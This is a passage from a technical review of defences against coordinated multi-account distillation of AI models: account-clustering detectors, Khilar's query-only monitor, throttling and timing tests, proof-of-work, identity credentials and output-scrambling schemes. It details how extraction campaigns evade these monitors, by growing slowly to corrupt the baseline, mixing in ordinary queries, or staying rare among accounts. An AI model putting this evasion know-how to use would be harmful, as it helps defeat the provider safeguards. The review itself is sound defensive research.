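for at least a fraction ρ of the *m* Pages. With ten Pages, ρ = 0.8 and Δ*t* of one hour, an account has to have liked at least eight of the ten, each within an hour of the group's central time for that Page. The Pages can be weeks apart.

CopyCatch starts with a guess at the Pages and central times. It collects the accounts that fit, adjusts the times and the choice of Pages to fit more accounts, and repeats this until the group stops growing. If people like a Page at random times over a year, about 1 in 4,400 Likes will fall within a particular two-hour window, so a single match could be a coincidence. The chance of matching on eight unrelated Pages is negligible. A television programme that mentions several Pages in one evening would produce the same pattern without coordination, because the times would no longer be independent.

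An account can like a Page only once, and CopyCatch was designed for actions of that kind. As *The Art of Social Bots* (2019), a review of research on automated accounts, explains, it can't find groups that repeat an action, such as uploading spam photos. *SynchroTrap*, which Cao and colleagues published in 2014, handles both. It treats two actions as matching if they are of the same kind, concern the same object (for example, the same app or network address) and happen within a set time of each other. The similarity of accounts A and B is the share of their combined actions that match,

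similarity = Σₖ |*Aₖ* ∩ *Bₖ*| / Σₖ |*Aₖ* ∪ *Bₖ*|,

where *Aₖ* and *Bₖ* are the accounts' actions on object *k*. The top of the fraction counts matches, and the bottom counts all the actions, with each matched pair counted once.

Suppose accounts A and B upload photos from the same address, and two uploads match if they are within 30 minutes of each other. A uploads at 9:00, 12:00, 15:00 and 18:00, and B at 9:10, 12:20, 15:05 and 21:00. The first three uploads from each account match. Counting each matched pair once reduces the eight uploads to five, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

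SynchroTrap combines comparisons over a longer period, such as a week, and then groups the accounts by *single-linkage clustering*. This method merges two groups when their most similar members are similar enough, so it can chain accounts together as described above. In a month of operation, SynchroTrap found 1,156 large campaigns and more than two million malicious accounts, an average of over 1,700 per campaign, with a reported precision of over 99%. Even an error rate just under 1% could mean that almost 20,000 of those accounts were innocent. The method also doesn't work in real time, so some campaigns would finish before it found them.

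*Fraudar*, by Hooi and colleagues (2016), looks for unusually dense connections and doesn't use timing. It draws links between accounts and the things they act on, such as products they review, and gives any set *S* of accounts and targets the density

*g*(*S*) = Σ *wᵢⱼ* / |*S*|,

where the sum covers the links inside the set and |*S*| is the number of accounts and targets in it. (The full version can also add points for accounts or targets that already look suspicious.) If every link counts as 1, fifty accounts that all review the same fifty products have 2,500 links among 100 members, a density of 25. A thousand ordinary customers who each review three of 100 products have 3,000 links among 1,100 members, a density of 2.7.

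Operators can disguise fake accounts by having them review popular products as well. Fraudar therefore gives less weight to links to popular targets, with *wᵢⱼ* = 1/log(*dⱼ* + 5), where *dⱼ* is the number of links to target *j*. A link to a product with a million reviews gets less than a third of the weight of a link to one with fifty. The disguise also doesn't change the links inside the fake group, so it doesn't lower that group's density.

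Checking every possible set would take far too long, so Fraudar starts with the whole graph, repeatedly removes the account or target that contributes least, and keeps the densest set found along the way. Hooi and colleagues proved that this set is at least half as dense as the densest one in the graph. On a graph of 1.47 billion Twitter follower links, they found a dense group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had tweets showing that they used follower-selling services.

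### From social networks to AI services

SynchroTrap's and Fraudar's results don't show how well the methods would detect accounts that distill a language model. Facebook and Twitter accounts act on public objects, and a fake Like has value only if it goes to the page that paid for it, so the accounts in a campaign have to converge on the same targets. A distiller gains more if each account asks something different, and an operator who spreads work over a pool of accounts normally sends each request through only one of them.

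High volumes also make timing less useful. If two unrelated accounts each send 20 requests a day at random times, on average fewer than one of the first account's daily requests will fall within a minute of one from the second. If each sends 860 a day, the average for accounts at Alibaba's reported peak, about 70% of the first account's requests will fall that close by chance. Counting only requests within a second of each other lowers this to about 2%, but real requests don't come at random times. Developers often schedule jobs for midnight or the start of an hour, and an outage makes thousands of programs retry together. A useful comparison would have to control for such patterns, perhaps by measuring how often unrelated accounts of similar size match at the same time of day.

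Ordinary communities on social networks can look coordinated. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) compared known Twitter disinformation campaigns with legitimate communities. They drew a daily graph of the accounts that behaved alike in each and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.98 on later activity from campaigns it had seen. The score fell to 0.71 on unfamiliar activity, mainly because false alarms rose. A provider that tests its detector only on variations of past campaigns could therefore overestimate how well it works.

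Khilar tried Fraudar on logs from a real chatbot service with planted campaigns. It caught each kind of campaign in at most 1% of weeks and raised false alarms in 2.9% of weeks without a campaign. The test used only queries, without shared cards, devices or other linking signals, so Fraudar might still work on an account graph built from those signals.

Khilar also tested a way to combine such signals with queries. The method started with 30% of a campaign's accounts and looked for others whose queries shifted in the same direction. It recovered 96–100% of the whole campaign. A few shared cards could provide that starting group, even if the operator had been careful with the remaining accounts. However, the test assumed that the investigator knew the campaign's size, and it used thresholds set on the same weeks as the test. A provider could do neither in practice. The test also assumed that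 the first 30% were correct. If a shared card had led to a company's employees instead, the search would presumably have found more people who do the same kind of work.

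## Detecting a coordinated group from its queries alone

An operator can give every account its own card, device and address, but the provider still receives every query those accounts send. *Query-only monitoring* looks for coordinated accounts in the content of those queries. The most detailed public study of it is an October 2026 preprint by Khilar, an independent researcher. Khilar built a monitor that searches each week's traffic for groups of accounts with the same unusual interests. Earlier methods compared clients in pairs or tested all the traffic at once, and their weaknesses help explain why a search for groups is needed.

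### Pairs of clients and windows of traffic

Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINet*, compared clients of image classifiers two at a time. People who copy a classifier tend to send pictures that differ from its training data. For each picture, FDINet takes the classifier's internal representation at several layers and measures its distance from typical training pictures of the same category. Clients that use the same copying method have similar distances. FDINet sets aside clients whose queries look ordinary, then applies a t-test to each remaining pair,

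*t* = (*x̄*₁ − *x̄*₂) / (*s* √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)).

Here *x̄*₁ and *x̄*₂ are the two clients' average distances, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of measurements, and *s* is their combined spread. If the p-value is above 0.05, FDINet treats the clients as colluding.

This is an unusual way to use a t-test, because a high p-value normally means only that the data don't show a difference. With few queries, the test would find no difference between most pairs of clients, so they would be classified as colluders. FDINet's experiment used 50,000 queries per client. An account sending six requests a day, the average for Moonshot's relay, would need almost 23 years to send that many.

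In a simulation with 100 clients, of which 2 to 20 colluded, FDINet detected collusion with over 91% accuracy. But the published formula averages only over pairs of the attacker's own clients, so the figure seems to be a detection rate that doesn't measure how often two innocent clients would match. FDINet also had trouble telling apart two copying methods that used the same image dataset. Two strangers using the same public dataset would presumably look like colluders too. Yao and colleagues expected their method to work for language models but left that to future work.

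Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested language-model traffic without separating it by account. Their detector takes a window of 1,500 queries from any number of accounts and uses an embedding model to convert each query into a list of numbers, so that queries on similar subjects end up close together. A function *k* measures how similar two queries are. The detector then compares the window's queries *x* with a batch of past ordinary queries *y* by calculating the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD),

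MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

If the window and the batch contain the same mix of subjects, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. The result grows when the window's queries resemble each other more than they resemble past traffic. The provider sets the threshold by comparing ordinary batches with each other, so it needs no examples of copying. Five percent of those comparisons exceed the threshold, but only 0.3% of windows of ordinary traffic set off an alarm, probably because a window's score is the average of 20 comparisons and so varies less than a single comparison.

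The detection rate depended on how much of the window came from a copier:

| Copier's share of the window | Windows detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The detector did much worse with smaller windows, catching only 1.2% in a separate test with 100 queries per window and a copier's share of 5%. It also doesn't show which accounts sent the suspicious queries. The ordinary queries in each test came from the same collection as the past queries, so the 0.3% doesn't account for changes in what people ask from one week to the next.

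### How the monitor finds a group

For chat traffic, Khilar's experiments used English messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The 50 planted colluders together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 each, to match the volume of a typical account. The monitor had no information about the number of colluders.

It begins by embedding each query *x* as a list of numbers *φ*(*x*), then summarises each account *a* with 300 sums of the form

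*ρₐ*(*ω*) = Σ exp(−*i* *ω* · *φ*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over the account's queries and *i* is the square root of −1. Each *ω* is a random direction through the space of subjects. Every query contributes an arrow of length one, and the arrow's angle depends on where the query lies along that direction. If an account keeps asking about one subject, its arrows point roughly the same way and add up to a long one. If it asks about many subjects, the arrows mostly cancel.

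Some subjects are always popular, so the monitor next subtracts what an ordinary account would have produced. Let *μ* and *V* be the average and the covariance of one query's contribution over the four preceding weeks, and *nₐ* the account's number of queries. The account's deviation from normal traffic is

*yₐ* = *V*^(−1/2) (*ρₐ* − *nₐμ*) / √*nₐ*.

Multiplying by *V*^(−1/2) puts all the directions on the same scale, so variation that is normal among users has little effect. Comparing against recent weeks also accounts for slow changes in what people ask about.

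The monitor then looks for accounts that deviate in the same direction. For every pair of accounts, it calculates *yₐ* · *y_b*, which is large and positive when both deviate the same way, and puts the results in a table with one row and one column per account. The table's leading *eigenvector* gives each account a weight, with the highest weights going to accounts that share the strongest common pattern. The smallest set of accounts that together hold half the total weight becomes the candidate group.

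In this first version, the table also multiplies each account's deviation by itself, so one person with a narrow interest can outweigh a whole group. Suppose a chemistry student deviates by 6 units towards chemistry, and two colluders each deviate by 3 units towards mathematics. The student's pattern has a strength of 6 × 6 = 36. The colluders' part of the table is a two-by-two block with 3 × 3 = 9 in every cell, and its leading eigenvalue gives their pattern a strength of only 18. If half of the colluders' queries are ordinary, their deviations shrink to 1.5 and the strength falls to 4.5.

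The improved version, *hollowed selection*, removes each account's product with itself and compares only directions. After subtracting the week's average deviation from every account, it uses

*R_ab* = *yₐ* · *y_b* / (|*yₐ*| |*y_b*|) for two different accounts, and *R_aa* = 0.

Leaving out the subtraction to keep the example simple, the patterns now compare as follows:

| | Student | Colluders, mathematics only | Colluders, half ordinary queries |
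|---|---|---|---|
| Strength in the first version | 36 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Strength after hollowing | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary queries make the colluders' deviations smaller but don't change the average direction of those deviations. In practice, ordinary queries also add random variation, so they can still make a group harder to find.

Finally, the monitor scores the candidate group *G* with

*T*(*G*) = log *S*_coarse(*G*) − log *S*_fine(*G*).

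Each *S* measures how concentrated the group's pooled queries are, compared with independent queries. The coarse *S* rises when queries share a broad subject, and the fine *S* rises when they are near-duplicates. *T* is high for a group that sends many different questions on one subject, but stays low for people who paste the same template, because their queries score high on both. Khilar calls the first version, which uses *T* without hollowing, the *two-scale test*. A third version, *multi-outlier selection*, scores up to 20 candidate groups and keeps the highest result.

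The monitor sets its threshold by calculating the same score for whole past weeks and taking a value that only 1% of those scores exceed. It uses whole weeks because shuffling past queries among accounts, though easier, would break up the homework groups and company scripts that it must not flag. Thresholds also go out of date. Those that Khilar set once, on early weeks, produced false alarms in 12% of later weeks that had no campaign.

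### Standing out from innocent groups

Some group has the highest score every week, even when there is no campaign. Khilar defines the *benign-coordination barrier* as the score that the highest-scoring innocent group exceeds in only a fraction α of weeks. A provider that accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks sets α to 0.01, and can detect a campaign only if the campaign's score is above that barrier. The provider can measure the barrier from innocent traffic, without having seen a campaign.

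If an innocent group sometimes behaves exactly as a campaign would, no monitor can do well. Suppose such a group appears in a fraction π of the weeks without a campaign. A monitor that sees only queries must raise an alarm about the innocent group as often as about the campaign, so at least π × (detection rate) of the innocent weeks produce false alarms. That can't be more than α, which means

detection rate ≤ α / π.

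If an innocent group sends queries identical to the campaign's in 10% of weeks, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 10% of such campaigns. To catch half of them, the provider would have to accept false alarms in at least 5% of innocent weeks. If the innocent group appears every week, the detection rate can't exceed the false-alarm rate, so the monitor is no better than raising alarms at random. Sun and colleagues' proof about split tasks uses similar reasoning and also depends on innocent and hostile accounts sending identical requests.

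A campaign that only resembles an innocent group is easier to detect, because small differences add up over time. Let *D* be the relative entropy between weekly scores with and without the campaign, which measures how much evidence an average week provides. If weeks are independent, the best test needs about ln(1/α)/*D* weeks on average. With α at 1%, that is about nine weeks if *D* is 0.5 and 46 weeks if imitation reduces *D* to 0.1.

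This also limits how much a patient operator can collect. The hardest campaign to detect consists of real users' queries with a slightly larger share of useful ones. If a share *p* of ordinary queries is useful to the operator anyway, then among *n* queries the number of extra useful ones that can go unnoticed is about

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) *n* ln(1/α)).

In the chat log, 1.48% of ordinary queries were about the kind of mathematics the campaigns sought. At 1,640 queries a week, a twelve-week campaign would send 19,680 queries, and about 291 of them would be useful if they matched ordinary traffic. The formula gives about 51 more, so the operator would get about 342 useful answers, compared with 19,680 for a campaign that made no effort to hide. The extra number grows with the square root of the number of queries, so four times as many queries would only double it, to about 102.

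The limit of 51 assumes an ideal monitor that knows which accounts to watch. If the monitor can see what kind of user each account resembles but not which accounts collude, the limit is on the number of accounts instead. Khilar estimates that about 14 accounts among 100,000 could pose as mathematics enthusiasts for twelve weeks, because only 0.25% of ordinary accounts resemble them. These calculations describe the best a defender could hope for, and the real monitor performed well below that level.

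### The test on 17 untouched weeks

Khilar repeatedly tested the later versions of the monitor on the same 24 weeks while developing them, which probably made those results too favourable. For a fairer test, Khilar froze the settings and ran the monitor once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. The plain campaigns sent generated mathematics problems, and the mixed ones were half ordinary user queries.

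| | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Plain campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Half ordinary queries | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Real users' queries, with extra mathematics | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Innocent benchmark run from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Innocent benchmark run from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

Hollowed selection was the only one of the three versions that still caught mixed campaigns. Its detection rate was 50% to 57% when Khilar varied the planted queries, 89% with another embedding model, and 96% when the monitor examined each week's whole population instead of smaller samples. Multi-outlier selection probably failed because choosing the highest of up to 20 scores also raises the scores of weeks without a campaign, which raises the threshold.

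The false alarm rate was about twice the 1% target, but the true rate is uncertain because all the false alarms fell in two or three of the 17 weeks. Because small rates add up over time, the monitor raised at least one false alarm within 16 weeks in about a quarter of simulated histories without a campaign.

For comparison, Khilar ran a version of Liu and colleagues' MMD test on the earlier 24 weeks. It caught 60% of plain mathematics campaigns but raised false alarms in 11.6% of innocent weeks, compared with 0.3% in its original evaluation. Much of the increase probably came from real week-to-week changes in traffic. When Khilar used the test weeks themselves to set both methods' false-alarm rates to 1%, the MMD test caught 58% of campaigns and the two-scale test caught 80%. This makes the comparison fairer, although no provider could set a threshold that way.

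Detection also depended on how narrow the campaign was. The two-scale test's 93% detection rate on the earlier weeks was for mathematics campaigns. It caught 62% of programming campaigns and only 1% of those that sent a broad mix of instructions. A company that wants to copy a model's general abilities would probably send something closer to the broad mix.

To measure how much a copier loses by evading the monitor, Khilar trained a small model on the answers each campaign would have collected. Before training, the model solved 3.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. Its score rose by 10.4 percentage points with the answers to 3,000 plain queries, and by 7.6 points when half of the 3,000 queries were ordinary. The best campaign that evaded every version of the monitor raised the score by 4.4 points, 42% of the plain campaign's gain.

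That result comes from one small model, and 4.4 points is a difference of about 18 problems out of 400. Another model, which already had some of the skill, gained 9.8 points from only 100 mathematics queries. It did just as well when half of the 100 queries were ordinary, so a copier with a model like this can hide its purpose without losing performance.

### Where the monitor fails

In the table, hollowed selection flagged an innocent benchmark run from ten accounts every week, just as it did a plain campaign. The monitor responds to any group whose interests differ from those in ordinary traffic, whatever the group's purpose. Khilar designed the score to pick out computer-generated training data, but on the earlier weeks the two-scale test caught 94% of campaigns that used human-written problems and 79% of those that used generated ones. Runs of a broad knowledge test set off alarms in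 only 2–7% of weeks, so an auditor's risk of being flagged depends heavily on the subject being tested.

A more basic problem is that colluders made up 14–50% of the accounts in each test window, a far larger share than they would on a real service. Khilar found no version that combined useful detection with an acceptable false-alarm rate when colluders were 2.5% of accounts or fewer. The 3,500 accounts behind Alibaba's reported peak would be 2.5% of a service with 140,000 accounts, and large providers have many more customers than that.

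To see why rarity matters, Khilar kept the 50 colluders and their queries the same and added more innocent accounts. The two-scale test caught every campaign among 250 total accounts but none among 10,000. The colluders' score stayed above the threshold throughout, but the monitor selected the wrong accounts because other patterns among innocent users had become stronger. Multi-outlier selection found 93–100% of plain campaigns even in these larger populations, but only with thresholds set from the test data. With thresholds a provider could set in practice, it raised false alarms 5% of the time.

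These larger populations combined accounts from different weeks of the year, which removed many of the trends and deadlines that make innocent people behave alike. Detecting a group might therefore be even harder on a real service of the same size. Innocent coordination also changes over time. One of Khilar's measures is the ratio of the strongest common pattern in a real week to the strongest after shuffling queries among accounts. It was 1.14 in the earlier weeks and 2.22 in the later ones.

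A campaign that grows slowly can corrupt the monitor's history. When the planted campaign built up over the eight preceding weeks, hollowed selection's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and multi-outlier selection's fell from 89% to zero. A longer history helps little, because the threshold is the score that only 1% of past results exceed. Once the campaign is present in more than 1% of the history, its own scores set the threshold. In an earlier trial with the two-scale test, comparing traffic with an old, uncorrupted period raised detection of a slow campaign from 12% to 44%, but also raised false alarms to 5.2%.

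Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness in their test. When copying queries made up 5% of the supposedly ordinary history, the false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 62.7%, because clean traffic looked unusual by comparison. The detection rate for windows in which a copier sent 5% of the queries fell to 0.3%, because those windows matched the corrupted history.

Relays may be undetectable from queries alone, because their queries come from real users. If a relay's accounts send the same mix of queries as ordinary accounts, the α/π bound applies with π close to 1. The mix might differ, for example if one account combines many strangers' conversations or the relay forwards only its most valuable requests. Khilar didn't simulate a relay, so how often such differences would reveal one is unknown.

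All of these results come from consumer conversations with one chatbot. Because network addresses stand in for accounts, someone who changes address counts as several users. Traffic from API customers could contain more innocent coordination or less. Khilar published the code and a record of 184 predictions made before the experiments, of which 74 failed, so other researchers can check the work. But only providers have the logs to repeat it under realistic conditions.

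### Testing a group by slowing it down

A provider can learn more by intervening. Khilar proposes *randomised throttling*, in which the provider slows a flagged group at random times and checks whether its work moves to other accounts. The provider first chooses the flagged group and the 50 other accounts whose queries most resemble the group's. Each week for 12 weeks, it tosses a coin to decide whether to slow the group. It then compares how many queries on the campaign's subject the 50 accounts sent in slowed and normal weeks, allowing for a delay of up to a week.

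Twelve coin tosses have 4,096 possible outcomes, or 4,094 excluding the two in which the provider slows the group every week or never. The p-value is the share of these schedules that would have produced a difference at least as large as the one observed. If 20 schedules would have, the p-value is about 0.5%. The calculation doesn't rely on past traffic, so a slow campaign can't distort it. If slowing the flagged group has no effect on the watched accounts, the false-alarm rate is correct no matter how their traffic changes.

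In simulations where the monitor had flagged about half the colluders, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to the unflagged half. Campaigns that didn't move their work lost 40% of their output. In 120 runs without a campaign, the test gave one false alarm at the 1% level. But the innocent accounts came from recorded logs, so they couldn't react to the throttling. On a live service, someone with a work account and a personal account might switch from one to the other when the first slowed down.

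Many companies deliberately set up their software to do this through failover, which sends work to a second account when the first is slow or unavailable. In Khilar's simulations, a team of 20 innocent accounts with failover set off the test in 82–98% of runs. The coin tosses can prove that the accounts share work but not that the work breaks any rules. The test takes almost three months, and at the precision measured in larger populations, the provider would slow about 16 to 42 innocent accounts for each campaign it caught.

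A follow-up preprint, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), replaces throttling with delays that customers would barely notice. For each request, the provider chooses at random, with even odds, whether to hold back the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds. The average added delay was 76 milliseconds. Many programs wait for one answer to finish before they send the next request. If a program sends that next request through another account, it will arrive slightly later when the previous answer was delayed, which links the two accounts. Irregular pauses between requests can hide the effect, and some ways of dividing work among accounts produce the same timing as unrelated customers.

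The follow-up also uses ordinary timing to extend a list of suspected accounts. Given 20% of a group's accounts, its method ranked the rest well above unrelated accounts for several kinds of group, with AUCs of 0.92 to 1.00. Classifiers that judge each account's prompts could supply the starting accounts. Khilar quotes a provider's claim that such classifiers ban tens of thousands of distillation accounts, often within two hours, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. However, one of the groups that the timing method identified most reliably was a legitimate company that split its work across ten accounts.

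Timing may help with relays, whose queries reveal little. In three hours of logs from a commercial AI service, Khilar's method picked out two groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, that had sent almost identical numbers of requests. It classified both as relays that used their accounts in rotation. The method failed to find similar groups that Khilar had planted in the same logs when it had no known accounts to start from.

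## Limiting what pooled accounts can learn without linking them

Signals that link accounts can fail, and in published tests, monitors that rely on queries alone work only when colluders are common. A provider that can't tell which accounts belong together can still make pooling less worthwhile by making accounts and queries more expensive, or by giving answers that lose some of their value when combined.

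### The price of an account

Suppose an operator wants answers to 100,000 queries and the provider limits each account to 500 over its lifetime. The operator needs 200 accounts, which cost $200 at $1 each or $10,000 at $50 each. If the limit is 500 a day instead, seven accounts can send 100,000 queries in 30 days, and they cost $350 at $50 each.

Closing accounts early raises the operator's costs because the operator needs more of them. If the provider bans accounts after 100 queries on average, an operator who wants to make 100,000 queries needs 1,000 accounts, which cost $50,000 at $50 each. The provider doesn't have to link the accounts, but it does have to notice each one eventually.

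Charging for accounts hinders copying a model far more than mapping its refusals. The 1,000 prompts that Rager and colleagues used to list the topics a model refuses would fit into two accounts, which would cost $100 at the higher price. The 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba would have cost $1.25 million. But that is only about 4 cents for each of the 28.8 million exchanges, and a company that wants a competitive model might well pay that.

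Operators also don't always pay the listed price. Someone using a stolen card or API key leaves the victim to pay, a rented account costs whatever its owner will accept, and a reseller spreads the price across its customers. Honest customers pay in full. If a million of them pay $50 each to open an account, they spend $50 million so that one operator has to spend $10,000. A deposit refunded after a few months of normal use would cost them less, though it would still exclude anyone who can't spare $50.

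### Charging in computation

A provider can charge for each query instead of each account, or require computing work for each query. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues made users' computers solve a puzzle before showing them a classifier's answer. The server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer looks for an ending that makes the hash of the whole string start with *k* zeros in binary. This takes 2*ᵏ* attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work, but the server can check the result with a single hash.

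The difficulty depends on how much a user's queries have revealed. To estimate this, the provider trains 50 or 250 separate models and lets them vote on each query. The more they disagree, the more the answer gives away. The provider adds up these costs for each user, takes the difference *x* from what an ordinary user would have accumulated after the same number of queries, and sets the puzzle time with

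*f*(*x*) = 1.0075*ˣ*.

On a model that recognizes handwritten digits, 10,000 ordinary queries took 84 seconds instead of 74. A copier who sent 10,000 unrelated pictures needed 21,283 seconds, about 290 times as long as before, but that is only about six hours on one computer because the original attack was so quick. A copier who had suitable pictures of digits needed 67 seconds instead of 59 to send 8,000 queries, and still produced a copy that was 99.5% accurate. People who distill language models with ordinary-looking prompts are probably more like this second copier.

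Splitting queries among accounts weakens this version of the defence because puzzle time grows exponentially with the excess. At an excess of 1,000, a puzzle takes about 1,760 times as long as it would with no excess. If ten accounts share the excess equally, each one's puzzle takes only 2.1 times as long. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the puzzle difficulty for each query separately, whoever sends it, so that splitting would not reduce the total work, but they leave this for future work. It would also require a way to measure how much a single query reveals about a language model, and the voting method was designed for classifiers with a fixed list of categories.

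### Identity checks and restricted tiers

An identity check requires something harder to buy in bulk than an email address. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a check for its API that required organisations to submit a government-issued ID to unlock its most advanced models. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so an operator who wanted 200 verified organisations in that time would have needed 200 IDs. The identity checks that Anthropic introduced for consumer users in July 2026 don't extend to its developer platform.

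Providers can also limit some models to a smaller group of customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Accounts without access can't directly test how those models respond. A smaller group is also easier to monitor. If 50 colluders all got into a tier of 1,000 accounts, they would make up 5% of it, which is above the range (2.5% or less) where Khilar found no usable detector.

The weak point is how customers qualify for more access. Anthropic found people exploiting educational, security research and start-up programmes, which exist because some customers have good reasons to ask for more access than others. People can also sell an account after verifying it, and a document check leaves the provider, or a company it hires, holding sensitive documents.

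### Proving one entitlement without a name

A provider that wants to limit each person to one account doesn't need to know who the person is. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a digital credential that proves only that its holder is a real person. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one. It could be a government, which might offer a credential to everyone with a tax number, or another trusted organisation. The authors include staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, and they don't recommend a particular design. In outline, such a system could work like this:

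1. The issuer checks, in person or from a physical document, that the applicant is eligible and has not already received a credential. It then signs one and stores it on the applicant's phone.
2. When the person signs up with an AI provider, the phone combines a secret in the credential with the provider's name to produce a pseudonym. The same credential always gives the same pseudonym at that provider and a different one everywhere else.
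3. The phone sends the pseudonym with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that convinces the provider that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing which one.
4. The provider opens one account for each pseudonym. If it bans the account, the person can't come back with a new email address, because the phone would produce the same pseudonym again.

The issuer can't trace where people use their credentials, and two providers can't match their customers' pseudonyms even if they and the issuer share everything they know.

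With a lifetime limit of 500 queries per person, the operator who wants 100,000 answers now needs 200 people's credentials. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single organisation controls access, but this weakens the limit. If a provider accepts five issuers and a person can get a credential from each, the operator needs only 40 people.

People can also sell or lend their credentials. The provider then sees a valid pseudonym, and the issuer can't notice that one operator holds 200 credentials, because the design hides how they are used. The operator still has to find 200 willing people, each of whom could permanently lose access to the provider's service, but that is a small risk for someone who doesn't use AI services. Tying a credential to one phone makes it harder to sell but not to lend, since the owner can leave the phone running the operator's software. Credentials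 also don't stop people from cooperating through their own accounts.

Anonymous tokens give more privacy than a pseudonym. They rely on *blind signatures*, a technique from the 1980s that lets a provider sign something without seeing it. The provider publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power *e* and the result to the power *d* gives back the original number, if one keeps only the remainder after dividing by *N*. All the steps below use remainders in this way:

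1. The customer's phone picks a random serial number *m* and a random disguise *r*, and sends the provider *m* × *rᵉ*.
2. The provider checks that the account has some of its allowance left, raises the number to the power *d* and returns the result, which equals *mᵈ* × *r*.
3. The phone divides by *r*. This leaves *mᵈ*, the provider's signature on a serial number that it has never seen.
4. Later, the phone sends *m* and *mᵈ* with a query but without an account name. The provider raises the signature to the power *e*, checks that it gets *m*, and records that serial number as spent.

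For example, suppose *N* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7, *m* = 5 and *r* = 2. The phone calculates 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 7. The provider calculates 7⁷ and returns its remainder, 28. The phone divides this by 2 to get the signature, 14. 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, so the signature matches the serial number. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and add further protections.

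If each account can collect 500 tokens a month, the provider can enforce that limit without knowing who sent which query. But it also can't tell that two queries came from the same person, unless a network address or the content reveals it. This makes stateful monitoring impossible even for a single account. A personhood credential's pseudonym avoids this problem because the provider can keep a history for each account.

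Tokens are also easier to sell. Nothing in a token identifies the person who collected it, so a provider that discovers misuse can't ban the seller. Each token works only once, though, so the operator would still have to buy 200 people's monthly allowances to send 100,000 queries in a month.

### Answers that don't fit together

Some defences accept that one party may control many accounts and make the answers those accounts receive hard to combine. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) describes one for image encoders, which turn a picture into a long list of numbers called a representation. Customers use these representations to train their own small models. A customer who sorts clothing photographs gets representations from a small part of the range the encoder can produce, while someone trying to copy the encoder needs them from most of it.

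B4B divides the range into 4,096 buckets and tracks the fraction *E* that each account has filled. It then adds random noise to the representations. With the settings in the main tests, the standard deviation of the noise is

σ = 10⁻⁶ × (10^(7.5*E*) − 1).

Customers with ordinary tasks filled less than 30% of the buckets, which keeps the noise level, σ, below 0.0002, where it does no harm. When 80% are filled, σ is 1, well above the roughly 0.5 at which accuracy on the test tasks fell to that of random guessing. But two accounts that each filled a different 40% would each get a σ of only 0.001, so tracking accounts separately would not stop a group.

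B4B therefore also changes each account's representations secretly, for example by reordering the numbers. The change is fixed for the life of the account, so a customer's own model can learn from the numbers as usual. On CIFAR10, a test using small pictures in ten categories, customers' accuracy was 90.2% with the full defence and 90.4% without it. Someone who wants to combine the numbers from two accounts must first send the same pictures from both to learn how the two sets of numbers correspond.

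*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2026) applies the same approach to graph neural networks, which make predictions about items in a network, such as academic papers linked by shared authors. It tracks how many of the network's natural communities an account has asked about. Both research teams measured how well a copied model performed when the person copying it used several accounts.

| Accounts | Copy of a B4B encoder (CIFAR10) | Copy of an ADAGE model (academic papers) |
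|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | Not reported at this query rate |
| 2 | 39.6% | 53.8% |
| 5 | 32.7% | 59.5% |
| 6 | 26.6% | Not reported |
| 10 | No usable data left | 66.8% |
| 20 | Not reported | 70.7% |

Without a defence, the copied encoder reached 68.1%. The copied graph model reached 87.3% with fewer queries than in the table, so that figure isn't directly comparable.

The two columns move in opposite directions as accounts are added. In the B4B test, the accounts shared 100,000 queries, and each used 10,000 to match its numbers to the others', so ten accounts had none left for copying. This result depends on the fixed total, and an operator who can afford more queries isn't bound by it. Even with the fixed total, two accounts did more than three times as well as one.

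In the ADAGE test, using more accounts produced a better copy, but matching them up took longer, from 0.9 hours for two accounts to 6.15 hours for 20. Xu and colleagues conclude that this would discourage copiers, because the matching takes 162 to 1,107 times the computation needed to train the model from scratch. Those figures imply that training takes about 20 seconds. Six hours of matching isn't worthwhile for a model that trains so quickly, but it would be trivial compared with months of training.

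Language models present a more basic difficulty because people have to be able to read their output, whereas a customer doesn't care what order the numbers in a representation come in. A provider could word its answers differently for each account, but a model trained on the pooled answers would still learn their common content. The method could still protect the encoders that some AI companies sell through their APIs, although a business with several accounts couldn't then compare representations across those accounts.

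ADAGE's treatment of category predictions shows what happens when the output can't be disguised. It gives a wrong category with probability

ρ = 1 / (1 + *e*^(10(1 − 2τ))),

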